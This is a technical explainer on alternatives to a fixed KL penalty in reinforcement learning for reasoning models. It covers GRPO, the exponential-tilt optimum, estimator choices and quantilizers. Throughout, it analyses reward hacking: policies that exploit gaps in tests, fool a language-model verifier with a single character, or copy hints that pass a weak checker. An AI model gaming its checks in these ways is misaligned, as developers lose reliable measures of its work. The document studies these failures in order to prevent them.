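# Alternatives to a fixed KL penalty in long reinforcement learning runs for reasoning models

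## The KL penalty in reasoning training and why long runs strain it

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Developers build much of that ability with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. The standard recipe also penalizes the model for moving away from the initial model (the model at the start of the reinforcement learning run). The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

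The KL penalty exists because rewards contain errors. An algorithm that maximises a flawed reward without limit tends to produce responses that exploit the flaw, which researchers call reward hacking. The penalty limits this by bounding the factor by which a high-reward response can gain probability relative to the initial model. In long runs, however, a model that learns to reason over thousands of tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) may have to move far from its starting point, and a penalty with a fixed weight opposes this more strongly the further the model moves. Many developers have dropped the penalty for reasoning tasks, and others have looked for a compromise between a fixed penalty and none.

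### From prompt to update

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek introduced it for its DeepSeekMath model to use fewer computing resources than PPO, an older method that needs a second network to estimate how well a response is going (*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, 2026). GRPO gets its estimate by comparing responses with one another. The model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt.

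*DAPO*, an open training system for mathematical reasoning that ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University released in March 2025, is an example of this loop. Each step begins with 512 problems. A frozen copy of the current policy generates 16 responses to each, up to 20,480 tokens long. A rule then compares each final answer with the known answer and returns 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. This is a verifiable reward, meaning that a program computes it. For programming tasks, the program would run unit tests.

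Next the algorithm turns rewards into advantages. For response $i$ in a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt,

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The few correct responses to a problem that the policy rarely solves therefore get large positive advantages. If all the responses in a group are correct, or all are wrong, their advantages are zero. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. The algorithm then makes 16 gradient updates that raise the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lower the probability of those with negative ones. After that, it copies the policy again and samples a new batch.

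The full GRPO objective, which the algorithm maximises, is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big(\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right],$$

$$r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}.$$

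Here $q$ is the prompt, $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of response $i$, $|o_i|$ is the response's length, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. The ratio $r$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the response was generated. The clip removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, for example, raising the probability of a token that started at 0.01 stops improving the objective once it passes 0.012. The last term is the KL penalty, which the KL coefficient $\beta$ weights against the reward.

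### Two older models in one formula

The objective contains two models besides the policy. They are easy to confuse because, in the standard scheme, both are earlier versions of the policy.

$\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the rollout policy, which generated the current batch of responses. In DAPO's configuration it is never more than 16 gradient updates old. It appears in the ratio, which is clipped to keep the policy close to $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ during training on that batch. Because the clip doesn't limit the total change across batches, the policy can still drift arbitrarily far over a long run.

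The KL penalty measures the policy's distance from a reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. In the standard scheme, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the initial model, frozen for the whole run, so even after ten thousand updates the KL term penalizes the policy's full distance from its starting point.

An exact KL divergence would need a sum over all possible responses, so implementations estimate it from the sampled tokens. The common estimator, K3, computes $\rho-\log\rho-1$ at each token, where $\rho=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. This is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. DeepSeek's December 2025 report, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, points out that K3 goes wrong when the policy gives a token far less probability than the reference model does. Differentiating K3 shows that the penalty pushes the token's probability back up with weight $\beta(\rho-1)$. If the token has probability 0.1 under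 the reference model and 0.0001 under the policy, and $\beta$ is 0.04, the weight is about 40, while advantages are mostly around 1. DeepSeek multiplies the estimate by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ because the rollout policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, generated the tokens. The weight then becomes $\beta\log\rho$ times that ratio, or about 0.28 in this example if the policy and rollout policy still agree on the token. Such tokens should become more common as a run moves further from its reference model, so some of the trouble that people blame on the penalty in long runs may come from its estimator.

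Papers sometimes use "KL penalty" to mean different things. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) gives its GRPO baseline a KL penalty with $\beta=0.04$. Its controlled experiments train small models from scratch, so there is no earlier model worth staying near, and the penalty is on distance from the rollout policy instead. Without that penalty, the baseline collapsed when reward came only at the end of an episode. This is good evidence for limiting each update, but it doesn't show whether a policy should stay near its initial model.

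### Why the penalty came in, and why DAPO dropped it

The penalty is older than reasoning models. It belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where, as the survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, describes, a reward model learned from human comparisons scores each response and a KL penalty anchors the policy to a reference model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lay out the reason. The initial model writes pairs of responses, people pick the better one of each pair, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. It has therefore only ever seen text of the kind the initial model writes. On other text its scores are extrapolation, and a policy under training will find the places where the extrapolation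 is too generous. One remedy is to keep collecting comparisons on the policy's new responses, which is expensive. The KL penalty is the cheap remedy. It works because the model at the anchor is also the model that supplied the reward model's training data, so distance from it is a fair stand-in for how far to trust the score. (The optimum of the penalised objective is an exponential tilt: the initial probabilities times exp(reward/$\beta$), rescaled to sum to one.)

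*DAPO* argues in a few lines that reasoning training does not need the KL penalty. It says that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the initial model, whereas a model learning long chains of reasoning can diverge a great deal from its start, so the restriction is unnecessary. This does not quite follow, because the distance an unrestricted policy moves is little evidence of whether the movement is harmless. The argument also needs the premise that the reward stays correct wherever the policy goes. *DAPO* comes near this premise only in the next passage, on a separate topic, where it prefers a rule-based reward because learned reward models suffer from reward hacking.

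Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that $\beta$ can be zero when a rule checks the answers. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, but a rule that checks answers is accurate everywhere, so they see no need to limit the policy's distance from the reference model. They add that dropping the reference model saves memory and computation, which can be reason enough for small teams. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics questions, was trained without the penalty because two H100 GPUs could not hold both the policy and a reference model.

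DAPO made it respectable to omit the KL penalty, but its results don't show how much the omission contributed. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 30 to 50 points with the same 32-billion-parameter base model. DAPO attributes this gain step by step to changes in clipping, sampling, loss averaging and the treatment of overlong responses, and its table of those steps has no row for the KL term.

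The premise that rewards are accurate also holds less often than "verifiable" suggests. Many answers are too varied in form for a rule to parse, so developers use a language model to check them. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes one such verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers had fine-tuned on about 20,000 judged answers. During training, the policy learned to fool it with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with a long run of meaningless text. Measured accuracy fell and the run eventually collapsed. Purely rule-based rewards can also be exploited, because they often reward the right format as well as the right answer, and Ackermann and colleagues report that policies can come to concentrate on the format. They conclude that omitting the KL penalty risks reward hacking when rewards come from reward models or language model judges. The premise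 looks sound for competition problems with integer answers, which DAPO trained on.

### NVIDIA's reply, and where the strain comes from

*Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, July 2025), which describes a prolonged training run on a small model, responds to the case for removing the KL penalty. It accepts that models diverge from their starting point during this kind of training, but says this observation often applies to base models, which have not been fine-tuned on worked examples. NVIDIA started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which could already produce coherent chains of reasoning, and reports that a penalty still helped keep training stable and stop the policy from narrowing early to a few kinds of response.

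The two positions differ less than they seem to. DAPO's base model scored near zero on AIME at the start, and keeping a policy close to a model that cannot yet do the task mostly holds learning back. Staying close is more useful when the starting model is already competent. NVIDIA also uses the penalty for a different purpose. Like DAPO, it trained on verifiable rewards and regarded them as free of the weaknesses of learned reward models. It mentions overfitting to spurious rewards, but it uses the penalty mainly for stability and variety. Its small coefficient is consistent with that purpose. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04, the DeepSeekMath value, as an example of what is common with verifiable rewards, while NVIDIA used 0.0001, which is 400 times smaller.

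In the whole-response form of the objective that Wang and colleagues derive, the training signal for a response is its reward minus $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and under the reference model. At $\beta=0.04$, a log ratio of 25 nats cancels a reward of 1, so a right answer at that distance scores no better than a wrong answer that both models would write with equal probability. In a 10,000-token response, if the policy has raised its preference for some phrase from 50% to 60%, each use adds 0.18 nats, and about 140 uses add up to 25 nats. This limit stays the same as responses get longer, but the policy has more places to differ from the reference model, which is the basic reason a fixed penalty suits long reasoning poorly. Long training runs make the problem worse because each update can increase the distance, while the reward for a right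 answer never rises above 1.

With NVIDIA's coefficient, the same allowance is 10,000 nats, or one nat per token, which seems too large to constrain the policy. Yet NVIDIA observed that the KL term could increasingly dominate the loss during training, until the policy hardly moved. One possible explanation is that NVIDIA used the uncorrected K3 estimator, in which a few tokens with extreme ratios can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Others have seen something similar. In *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, Pan (2026) reviewed the public issue threads of seven open-source training frameworks. Of the 48 threads that reported a training failure, three described a KL penalty that kept growing.

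### Who keeps the penalty now

Pan also read the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to Ling and Ring 2.6 in June 2026. At least four of the models drop the KL term. The number could be higher because some reports may not mention the removal; the report for OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, contains no detail on its training method. Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the recent models whose developers dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. All seven software frameworks let users switch off the penalty through its coefficient, and TRL, Hugging Face's library, now sets that coefficient to zero by default.

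Pan finds that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 keeps the objective of its predecessor, K1.5, which includes a KL term. This term measures distance from the policy at the start of the current iteration, so it limits drift less tightly than a penalty measured from the initial model.

DeepSeek-V3.2 is the most informative case because DeepSeek trained it for thousands of reinforcement learning steps, on a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pre-training cost, and kept the KL term in the objective. DeepSeek reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can give better results in some domains, such as mathematics. It gives no coefficients, so it is unclear how much the penalty varied by domain in the final run. A single training stage covers reasoning, agent tasks and general requests. Rules score the reasoning and agent tasks, while a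 generative reward model with a rubric for each prompt scores the general requests. The differences between domains fit the original rationale for the penalty, since a policy has the most to gain by drifting from the reference model when a learned model scores its outputs, though DeepSeek does not give this as the reason.

Use of the fixed penalty now varies more by type of reward than by developer. It has declined most in mathematics and is easier to justify where a learned model computes the score. The choice is hardest for long runs that mix both kinds of task, and there are five alternatives to keeping a fixed penalty or dropping the penalty entirely. A reference reset replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy from time to time, which returns the measured distance to zero. A moving-average reference follows the policy continuously by using an exponential moving average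 of its weights. A declining coefficient keeps the initial model as the reference and lowers $\beta$ as the run proceeds. A selective penalty applies only at some tokens. A trust region limits how far the policy may move from the rollout policy in one update but does not limit the total distance.

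## What a fixed KL penalty guarantees and under which conditions

When the reference model is frozen and the coefficient is fixed, a few lines of algebra give the policy that maximises the penalised objective. Developers wanted the penalty because of that policy's properties, and a good replacement would keep as many of them as possible. But the algebra assumes conditions that reasoning runs mostly lack, such as a coefficient large enough to matter and a penalty on whole responses instead of single tokens.

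### The optimum is an exponential tilt

Take one prompt and treat each complete response $y$ as a single choice. Let $p_0(y)$ be its probability under the initial model, $p(y)$ its probability under the policy, and $R(y)$ its reward. The objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence:

$$J(p)=\sum_y p(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

Now define a candidate for the optimum,

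$$p^*(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $R(y)=\beta\log\big(p^*(y)/p_0(y)\big)+\beta\log Z$. Putting this in place of $R(y)$ in the objective makes the $p_0$ terms cancel:

$$J(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}.$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The sum in the second is the KL divergence of the policy from $p^*$, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so $p^*$ is the only optimum. This distribution is the exponential tilt, which *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) cites from papers going back to 2010.

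At the tilt, the training signal $R-\beta\log(p/p_0)$ equals $\beta\log Z$ for every response, so moving probability from one response to another gains nothing.

Four properties follow directly from the formula.

1. Preserved odds: two responses with equal reward keep the odds that they had under the initial model.
2. Bounded preference: if one response earns $d$ more reward than another, its odds against the other grow by a factor of exactly $\exp(d/\beta)$.
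3. Bounded amplification: if rewards lie between 0 and 1, an event with initial probability $p$ ends with probability at most $p\cdot\exp(1/\beta)$. This holds because no response's weight grows by more than $\exp(1/\beta)$, while $Z$ is at least 1.
4. No new behaviour: a response that the initial model never writes keeps probability zero.

A language model gives every string of tokens some positive probability, so exact zeros do not occur. In practice, the last property means that extremely rare responses stay extremely rare, and bounded amplification gives a numerical limit on how much more likely they can become.

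### A worked example

Suppose that on some programming problem the initial model writes a correct program with probability 0.19, exploits a gap in the tests with probability 0.01, and fails the tests with probability 0.80. The reward is 1 for a correct program, 1.1 for an exploit, and 0 for a failure. The extra 0.1 could come from a bonus for short programs, which is easy to earn by special-casing the tests.

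Without a penalty, the best policy always writes the exploit because its reward is 0.1 higher. With $\beta=0.5$, the three weights before rescaling are $0.19\,e^{2}\approx1.404$, $0.01\,e^{2.2}\approx0.090$ and $0.80$. They sum to 2.294, so the optimal policy is about 0.612 correct, 0.039 exploit and 0.349 wrong. The odds of the exploit against the correct program rise only by a factor of $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$, from 1/19 to about 1/16. The KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.48 nats.

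Lowering the coefficient changes the result as follows.

| $\beta$ | Correct | Exploit | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.384 | 0.022 | 0.594 |
| 0.5 | 0.612 | 0.039 | 0.349 |
| 0.2 | 0.897 | 0.078 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.000 |
| 0.04 | 0.609 | 0.391 | 0.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000 |

As $\beta$ decreases down the table, the average reward keeps rising, but the probability of a correct program peaks at about 0.9 and then collapses. Below $\beta\approx0.034$, the exploit is more likely than the correct program. If the exploit earned exactly 1, the same reward as a correct program, the optimum would preserve the reference model's odds between the two. It would instead approach 0.95 correct and 0.05 exploit as $\beta$ fell.

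### Quantilizers and the Bayesian reading

Bounded amplification has a precedent in work on safe agents. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposed an alternative to agents that always pick the action with the highest expected utility. A quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution over actions, keeps the top fraction $q$ by expected utility, and samples from what remains. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution, so expected harm of any kind grows by at most the same factor. The designer does not have to know what the harm is, so the guarantee is useful when the utility function leaves something out.

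The tilt offers the same guarantee with $\exp(1/\beta)$ in place of $1/q$, so $\beta=0.5$ corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.135. When a checker returns only 0 or 1, the tilt approaches the initial model restricted to passing responses as $\beta$ falls toward zero. This limit is exactly a quantilizer whose $q$ is the initial pass rate. If the initial model passes 20% of the time, no passing response becomes more than five times as likely, however small $\beta$ is. If it passes once in 10,000 attempts, that bound rises to 10,000. A rare exploit can then make up a large share of passing responses, so the guarantee is weakest on the hardest problems.

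Both versions are relative to a starting point. They are worth having only if the initial model's behaviour is acceptable to begin with.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley, in *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference* (2022), interpret the same formula as Bayesian inference. The initial model is the prior, $\exp(R/\beta)$ is the likelihood, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. On this view, the penalty restrains training and also helps define its target, which would otherwise collapse to the highest-scoring response.

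The Bayesian reading also helps us judge whether a value of $\beta$ is sensible, because it treats a reward gap of $d$ as $d/\beta$ nats of evidence that one response is better than another. At $\beta=0.0001$, a gap of 1 counts as 10,000 nats. That is defensible for an exact checker of integer answers, because an answer that fails is wrong. But a gap of 0.1 from a formatting bonus or a rubric counts as 1,000 nats, and no rubric is reliable enough to justify that. A tiny coefficient is therefore much safer with 0/1 rewards than with graded ones.

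### Coefficients in use leave the amplification bound empty

Bounded amplification constrains an event with initial probability $p$ only if $p\cdot\exp(1/\beta)$ is below 1. This requires a $\beta$ above about 0.22 for an event with initial probability 0.01, and above about 0.07 for a one-in-a-million event. At the DeepSeekMath value of 0.04, $\exp(1/\beta)$ is about $7\times10^{10}$. At NVIDIA's 0.0001, it has more than 4,000 digits, so the bound doesn't constrain any event of practical interest.

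GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ weakens the penalty a little more, because its weight relative to the raw reward becomes $\beta\sigma$. For 0/1 rewards, $\sigma$ is at most 0.5 and only about 0.1 when the policy succeeds 99% of the time, so the penalty has little weight on prompts that the policy has nearly mastered. This does not affect the runs of Ackermann and colleagues, which use Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division.

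Even very small coefficients seem to matter. Zhang and Ba use $\beta=0.001$ and report that some positive penalty was necessary to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights. NVIDIA reports something similar for its prolonged run. The amplification bound is too loose to constrain the model at these values, so the benefit must come from how the penalty affects the course of training.

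Preserved odds may be the part of the guarantee that survives. At the optimum, any positive $\beta$ preserves the reference model's odds between responses that differ only in ways that don't affect the reward, such as phrasing. The reward doesn't constrain these odds, so without the penalty, sampling noise can push them anywhere. Suppose a common phrase has drifted by one nat. Advantages are of size about 1, so over DAPO's batch of 8,192 responses the noise in the phrase's average advantage is about 0.011. At $\beta=0.001$, the penalty's pull is 0.001, which would stand out from the noise after roughly 120 batches. At $\beta=0.0001$, it would take about 12,000. This crude estimate suggests that a tiny penalty can stabilise a long run without limiting how far the policy moves to gain reward.

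### Token-level penalties ignore later divergence

The tilt is the optimum for a penalty on whole responses. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 RLHF model, used such a penalty, including the log ratio of the complete response in its reward. GRPO puts a KL term into the loss at each token. The two methods produce different updates, even though the log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens.

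Let $\ell_n$ be the log of the ratio of token $n$'s probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Zhang and Ba show that a response-level penalty weights the update at token $n$ by $\sum_{m\ge n}\ell_m$, which includes the divergence of that token and all later ones. A token-level penalty weights it by $\ell_n$ alone. If an early token commits the response to an approach that is unlikely under the reference model, the token-level penalty therefore doesn't penalize that token for the unlikely steps that follow.

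This changes the endpoint of training as well as its speed. With an exact token-level penalty, training settles only when, after every prefix, the policy is proportional to the initial model times $\exp(Q/\beta)$, where $Q$ is the expected reward after each possible next token. Multiplying these factors along a response gives

$$\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}=\frac{R(y)-V}{\beta}+\sum_n \mathrm{KL}_n(y),$$

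where $V$ is the policy's average reward on the prompt and $\mathrm{KL}_n(y)$ is the divergence between the policy's and the initial model's next-token distributions at position $n$ of this response. The exponential tilt has the same form, except that its last term is one constant for all responses. Under a token-level penalty the last term varies, so responses with equal reward no longer keep their odds. The odds shift toward responses along which the policy has diverged more.

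For example, suppose an initial model begins a solution in one of two equally likely ways. Opening A always leads to a right answer, and opening B leads to one only 1 time in 100. With a response-level penalty and $\beta=0.1$, right answers through B stay one hundredth as common as those through A. With a token-level penalty, the policy can learn to finish B correctly more than 99% of the time, and the penalty on the choice of opening does not include the later divergence from the initial model that this requires, so right answers through B end up about 95% as common as those through A.

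Developers want this if B is a proof technique that the model has just mastered. But if the rare ending of B is an exploit that passes the check, its odds relative to an honest solution have grown by a factor of 95, even though both earn the same reward. Coefficients that vary from token to token change the endpoint again.

The practical evidence favours the token-level version. Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine and averaged its accuracy over seven datasets. WARP, an earlier method with a response-level penalty and a moving-average reference, reached 10.6%, while plain GRPO reached 31.2%. GRPO with a token-level penalty and a moving-average reference reached 34.8%. The comparison is between whole methods, so the form of the penalty may not explain the entire gap. But a response-level penalty could hurt when traces are long, because it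 adds thousands of noisy log ratios to a single reward.

### The usual estimator penalises a different divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. The KL term in the objective above is the reverse KL, which averages the log ratio over responses from the policy. It is large when the policy often produces responses that the reference model rarely produces. The forward KL averages over responses from the reference model, and is large when the policy stops producing responses that the reference model produces.

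Zhang and Ba compare K3, GRPO's usual estimator, with two other common ones. As before, $\rho=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ at the sampled token.

| Estimator | Formula | Average value | Average gradient in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | $-\log\rho$ | reverse KL | zero |
| K2 | $(\log\rho)^2/2$ | neither KL | reverse KL |
| K3 | $\rho-1-\log\rho$ | reverse KL | forward KL |

The values and gradients disagree because automatic differentiation holds the sampled token fixed, so it omits how a weight change affects which tokens the policy samples. When K1 is used in the loss, its gradient therefore averages to zero, although the logged KL value is correct. With K3, the logged value estimates the reverse KL, but the gradient minimises the forward KL. Multiplying the estimate by the ratio of the policy's probability to a frozen copy of that probability corrects the gradient. The ratio equals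 1, so the value does not change, but its derivative supplies the missing term. DeepSeek-V3.2's correction works in much the same way.

With a forward KL penalty, the optimum is no longer an exponential. Zhang and Ba derive it as

$$p(y)=\frac{\beta\,p_0(y)}{c-R(y)},$$

where the constant $c$ exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. In the programming example, if each kind of program were a single token, $\beta=0.5$ would give $c\approx1.164$ and an optimum of about 0.579 correct, 0.078 exploit and 0.344 wrong. The exploit is twice as likely as under the tilt. Its reward is close to $c$, where small differences in reward have large effects.

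The difference is much larger for rare responses. Suppose one response in a trillion earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. At $\beta=0.5$, the tilt raises its probability to about 7 in a trillion, within the limit set by bounded amplification, while the forward KL optimum raises it to one half. In general, the forward KL optimum gives such a response a probability of about $1-\beta$ however rare it was, which is 96% at $\beta=0.04$. This can happen because the forward KL only requires the policy to keep some probability on every response that the initial model can produce, and a small remainder is enough for that. Preserved odds still hold under the forward KL because its formula treats equal rewards equally, but bounded preference and bounded amplification no longer do.

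A GRPO run with a K3 penalty toward the initial model has protection against losing variety. However, the optimum of its objective does not prevent the amplification of a rare exploit, which the penalty was originally meant to prevent.

Reasoning training may well need to protect the variety of the policy's choices. Zhang and Ba also tested a less noisy estimator that computes the divergence exactly over the 32 most likely tokens and samples one token for the rest. With a moving-average reference in the search task, the forward version averaged 42.3% and the reverse version 36.4%. The forward version kept the policy's entropy, a measure of that variety, higher for most of training. The reverse version rose to 42.5% when Zhang and Ba added a term that moves probability from the most likely tokens to the others.

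### Training stops before the optimum

All four properties describe the endpoint of training, and real runs stop before reaching it. The policy starts out equal to the initial model, where the gradient of the KL divergence is zero, so the penalty has no effect on the first update. It grows only as the policy moves away. In a short run, the penalty may have almost no effect, and the policy stays close to the initial model because there are few updates.

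Finite sampling gives some protection too. A run with DAPO's batch size would sample about 82 million responses over 10,000 steps. An exploit with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being sampled would almost certainly never appear among them, and an algorithm cannot reinforce a response it never samples. The protection is weaker if the exploit has intermediate stages that each earn some reward, because training can make each stage common before the next one appears.

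One guarantee does hold along the way. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider training by exact gradient ascent on a 0/1 reward with a fixed penalty. The objective never falls below its starting value, and the KL divergence starts at zero. The cost of the penalty therefore cannot exceed the reward gained, so at every moment

$$\mathrm{KL}\le\frac{1-\text{initial pass rate}}{\beta}.$$

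With an initial pass rate of 20%, the limit is 1.6 nats at $\beta=0.5$, 20 nats at 0.04 and 8,000 nats at 0.0001.

A limit on the KL divergence is a much weaker guarantee than the tilt, however. Moving all probability onto an event with initial probability $p$ takes only $\log(1/p)$ nats, which is 4.6 nats for the exploit in the programming example, and partial moves take less. A policy within 1.6 nats of the initial one can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 15%, whereas the tilt at $\beta=0.5$ keeps it below 8 in a million. Nothing suggests that training with a penalty tends toward such a policy, but a small KL divergence alone does not rule it out. The stronger guarantee depends on how the tilt distributes the change in probability across outputs, so a run that stops early has only the limit on the KL divergence.

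### A limit on distance is not a choice of direction

In the programming example, too, policies at the same distance from the initial model can behave differently. The tilt at $\beta=0.5$ lies 0.48 nats from the initial model and writes the exploit 3.9% of the time. Another policy at the same distance writes the exploit 21.6% of the time, a correct program 15.0% of the time and a wrong one 63.4% of the time. The KL penalty is the same for both, so only the reward distinguishes them, and the penalty cannot correct a reward that favours the wrong policy.

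Moya and colleagues turn this into an impossibility result. They assume a checker that passes every correct response and also some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. They then consider a second world in which the correct responses and the hacks are swapped. The checker returns the same rewards in both worlds, so training produces the same record and updates. An update that makes hacks rarer in the first world therefore makes correct responses rarer in the second. So no method that relies only on the checker and the policy can guarantee fewer hacks without also making correct responses rarer. The result applies to the KL penalty because the penalty depends only on the policy and the reference model.

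The proof is sound, but it assumes that both worlds are possible. A developer who has read a sample of the initial model's passing responses and found nearly all of them honest can rule out the swapped world. The case for a KL penalty has always rested on this kind of knowledge. The result shows that this knowledge must come from outside training. When the developer has it, the penalty ties the frequency of hacks to a starting value known to be low.

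Their experiments suggest how much preserving the odds could help. They trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right but whose beginning was wrong, so copying the hint passed the check. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mix of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% failures. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of responses to test prompts passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

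Correct responses and hacks earned equal reward here. If the fine-tuned model roughly reproduced its training mix, a KL penalty toward that model would have kept the two equally common at any $\beta$, and about half of the passing responses would have been correct. That is far better than 2.2%, but still poor. The penalty could at best have stopped the shift toward hacks. Moya and colleagues reversed it by adding a correction based on audits, which reveal whether a passing response is really correct. Correctness reached 97.2%, or 95.2% when they audited only a quarter of the passing responses.

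Preserving the initial odds can also do harm. If each kind of response has its own adjustable score and training one score does not affect the others, the growth condition in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* implies that hacks gain on correct responses only when they make up more than half of all passing responses. Hacks that start at 5% of passing responses would then dwindle without a penalty, but a penalty would hold them at 5%. Language models share weights across responses, so it is not safe to assume that the scores are independent. In the paper's small simulations with shared features, correctness rose when hacks began at 10% of passing responses, rose and then fell when they began at 30%, and fell throughout the recorded period when they began at 50%.

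A second version of the objection comes from work on learned reward models. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue that limiting distance from the reference policy suppresses useful improvement without fixing the real problem, a wrong objective. Their method changes the reward instead. It considers a set of plausible errors in the reward model and looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy for the same version of the reward. In practice, this adds a bonus for high-scoring responses that the policy seldom writes.

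One study compared methods for training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct against one reward model. It scored the results with a stronger reward model and recorded each method's best score and the distance from the initial model at that point. Three methods peaked at almost the same distance, between 32 and 34 nats, but the regret method raised the stronger model's score by 1.43, averaging over several reward models raised it by 0.94, and a method that guards against the worst-case reward raised it by 0.79. Distance therefore does not determine quality, though it still matters because every method in the study could deteriorate after drifting too far. None of the training losses included a KL penalty, so the study does not show whether the regret method would beat a well-tuned one.

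The same paper contains a good statement of what distance does control. Let $h(y)$ be the size of the reward's error on response $y$. For every $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[h]\le\frac1\lambda\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)+\log\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big].$$

If the reward is accurate on the initial model's responses, its average error on the policy's responses can grow only as the policy moves away from the initial model. In the programming example, the error is 1.1 on the exploit and zero elsewhere. At a distance of 0.48 nats, the best choice of $\lambda$ limits the average error to 0.24. The tilt's error is 0.04, but the error of the bad policy described above is exactly 0.24, so no bound based on distance alone can be tighter. The regret method uses KL divergence in this way, relying less on the reward as the policy moves away.

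Ackermann and colleagues also try to steer the policy rather than keep it close to the reference model. They subtract a multiple of the squared length of the reward gradient from the objective, which favours policies whose reward changes little under small changes to the weights. They argue that exploits tend to be sharp peaks in the reward, where a slight change in the response loses the reward. They acknowledge that the theory assumes continuous actions, whereas tokens are discrete, and does not cover rewards that are wrong over a broad, flat region. Moya and colleagues give the extreme case of a checker that passes every response, which makes both the gradient and the correction zero everywhere.

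The most serious objection for learned rewards is that their errors may have heavy tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that a policy can then obtain arbitrarily high reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while being no more useful than the initial model. Suppose the policy copies the initial model except that, with a small probability $\delta$, it writes a response whose reward exceeds some high threshold $t$. If the initial model exceeds $t$ with probability $\varepsilon$, this change adds at most $\delta\log(1/\varepsilon)$ nats of KL divergence and raises the average reward by about $\delta t$. For a heavy tail with $\varepsilon=1/t$, a threshold of one million and a KL limit of 0.01 nats, $\delta$ is about 0.0007 and the average reward rises by more than 700. The policy still behaves like the initial model 99.9% of the time, so it has learned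 almost nothing useful.

For such a reward, the sum $Z$ in the tilt is infinite, and no optimum exists at any $\beta$. Kwa and his co-authors measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, so this is more a risk for possible rewards than a known problem with current ones. A 0/1 check has no tails, and clipping a learned reward to a fixed range restores both the optimum and the amplification bound. GRPO similarly limits the effect of extreme rewards by normalising within groups. In a group of 16, a single response with an enormous reward gets an advantage of at most 3.9, the same as one correct answer among 15 wrong ones.

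## Resetting the reference model: NVIDIA's prolonged training runs

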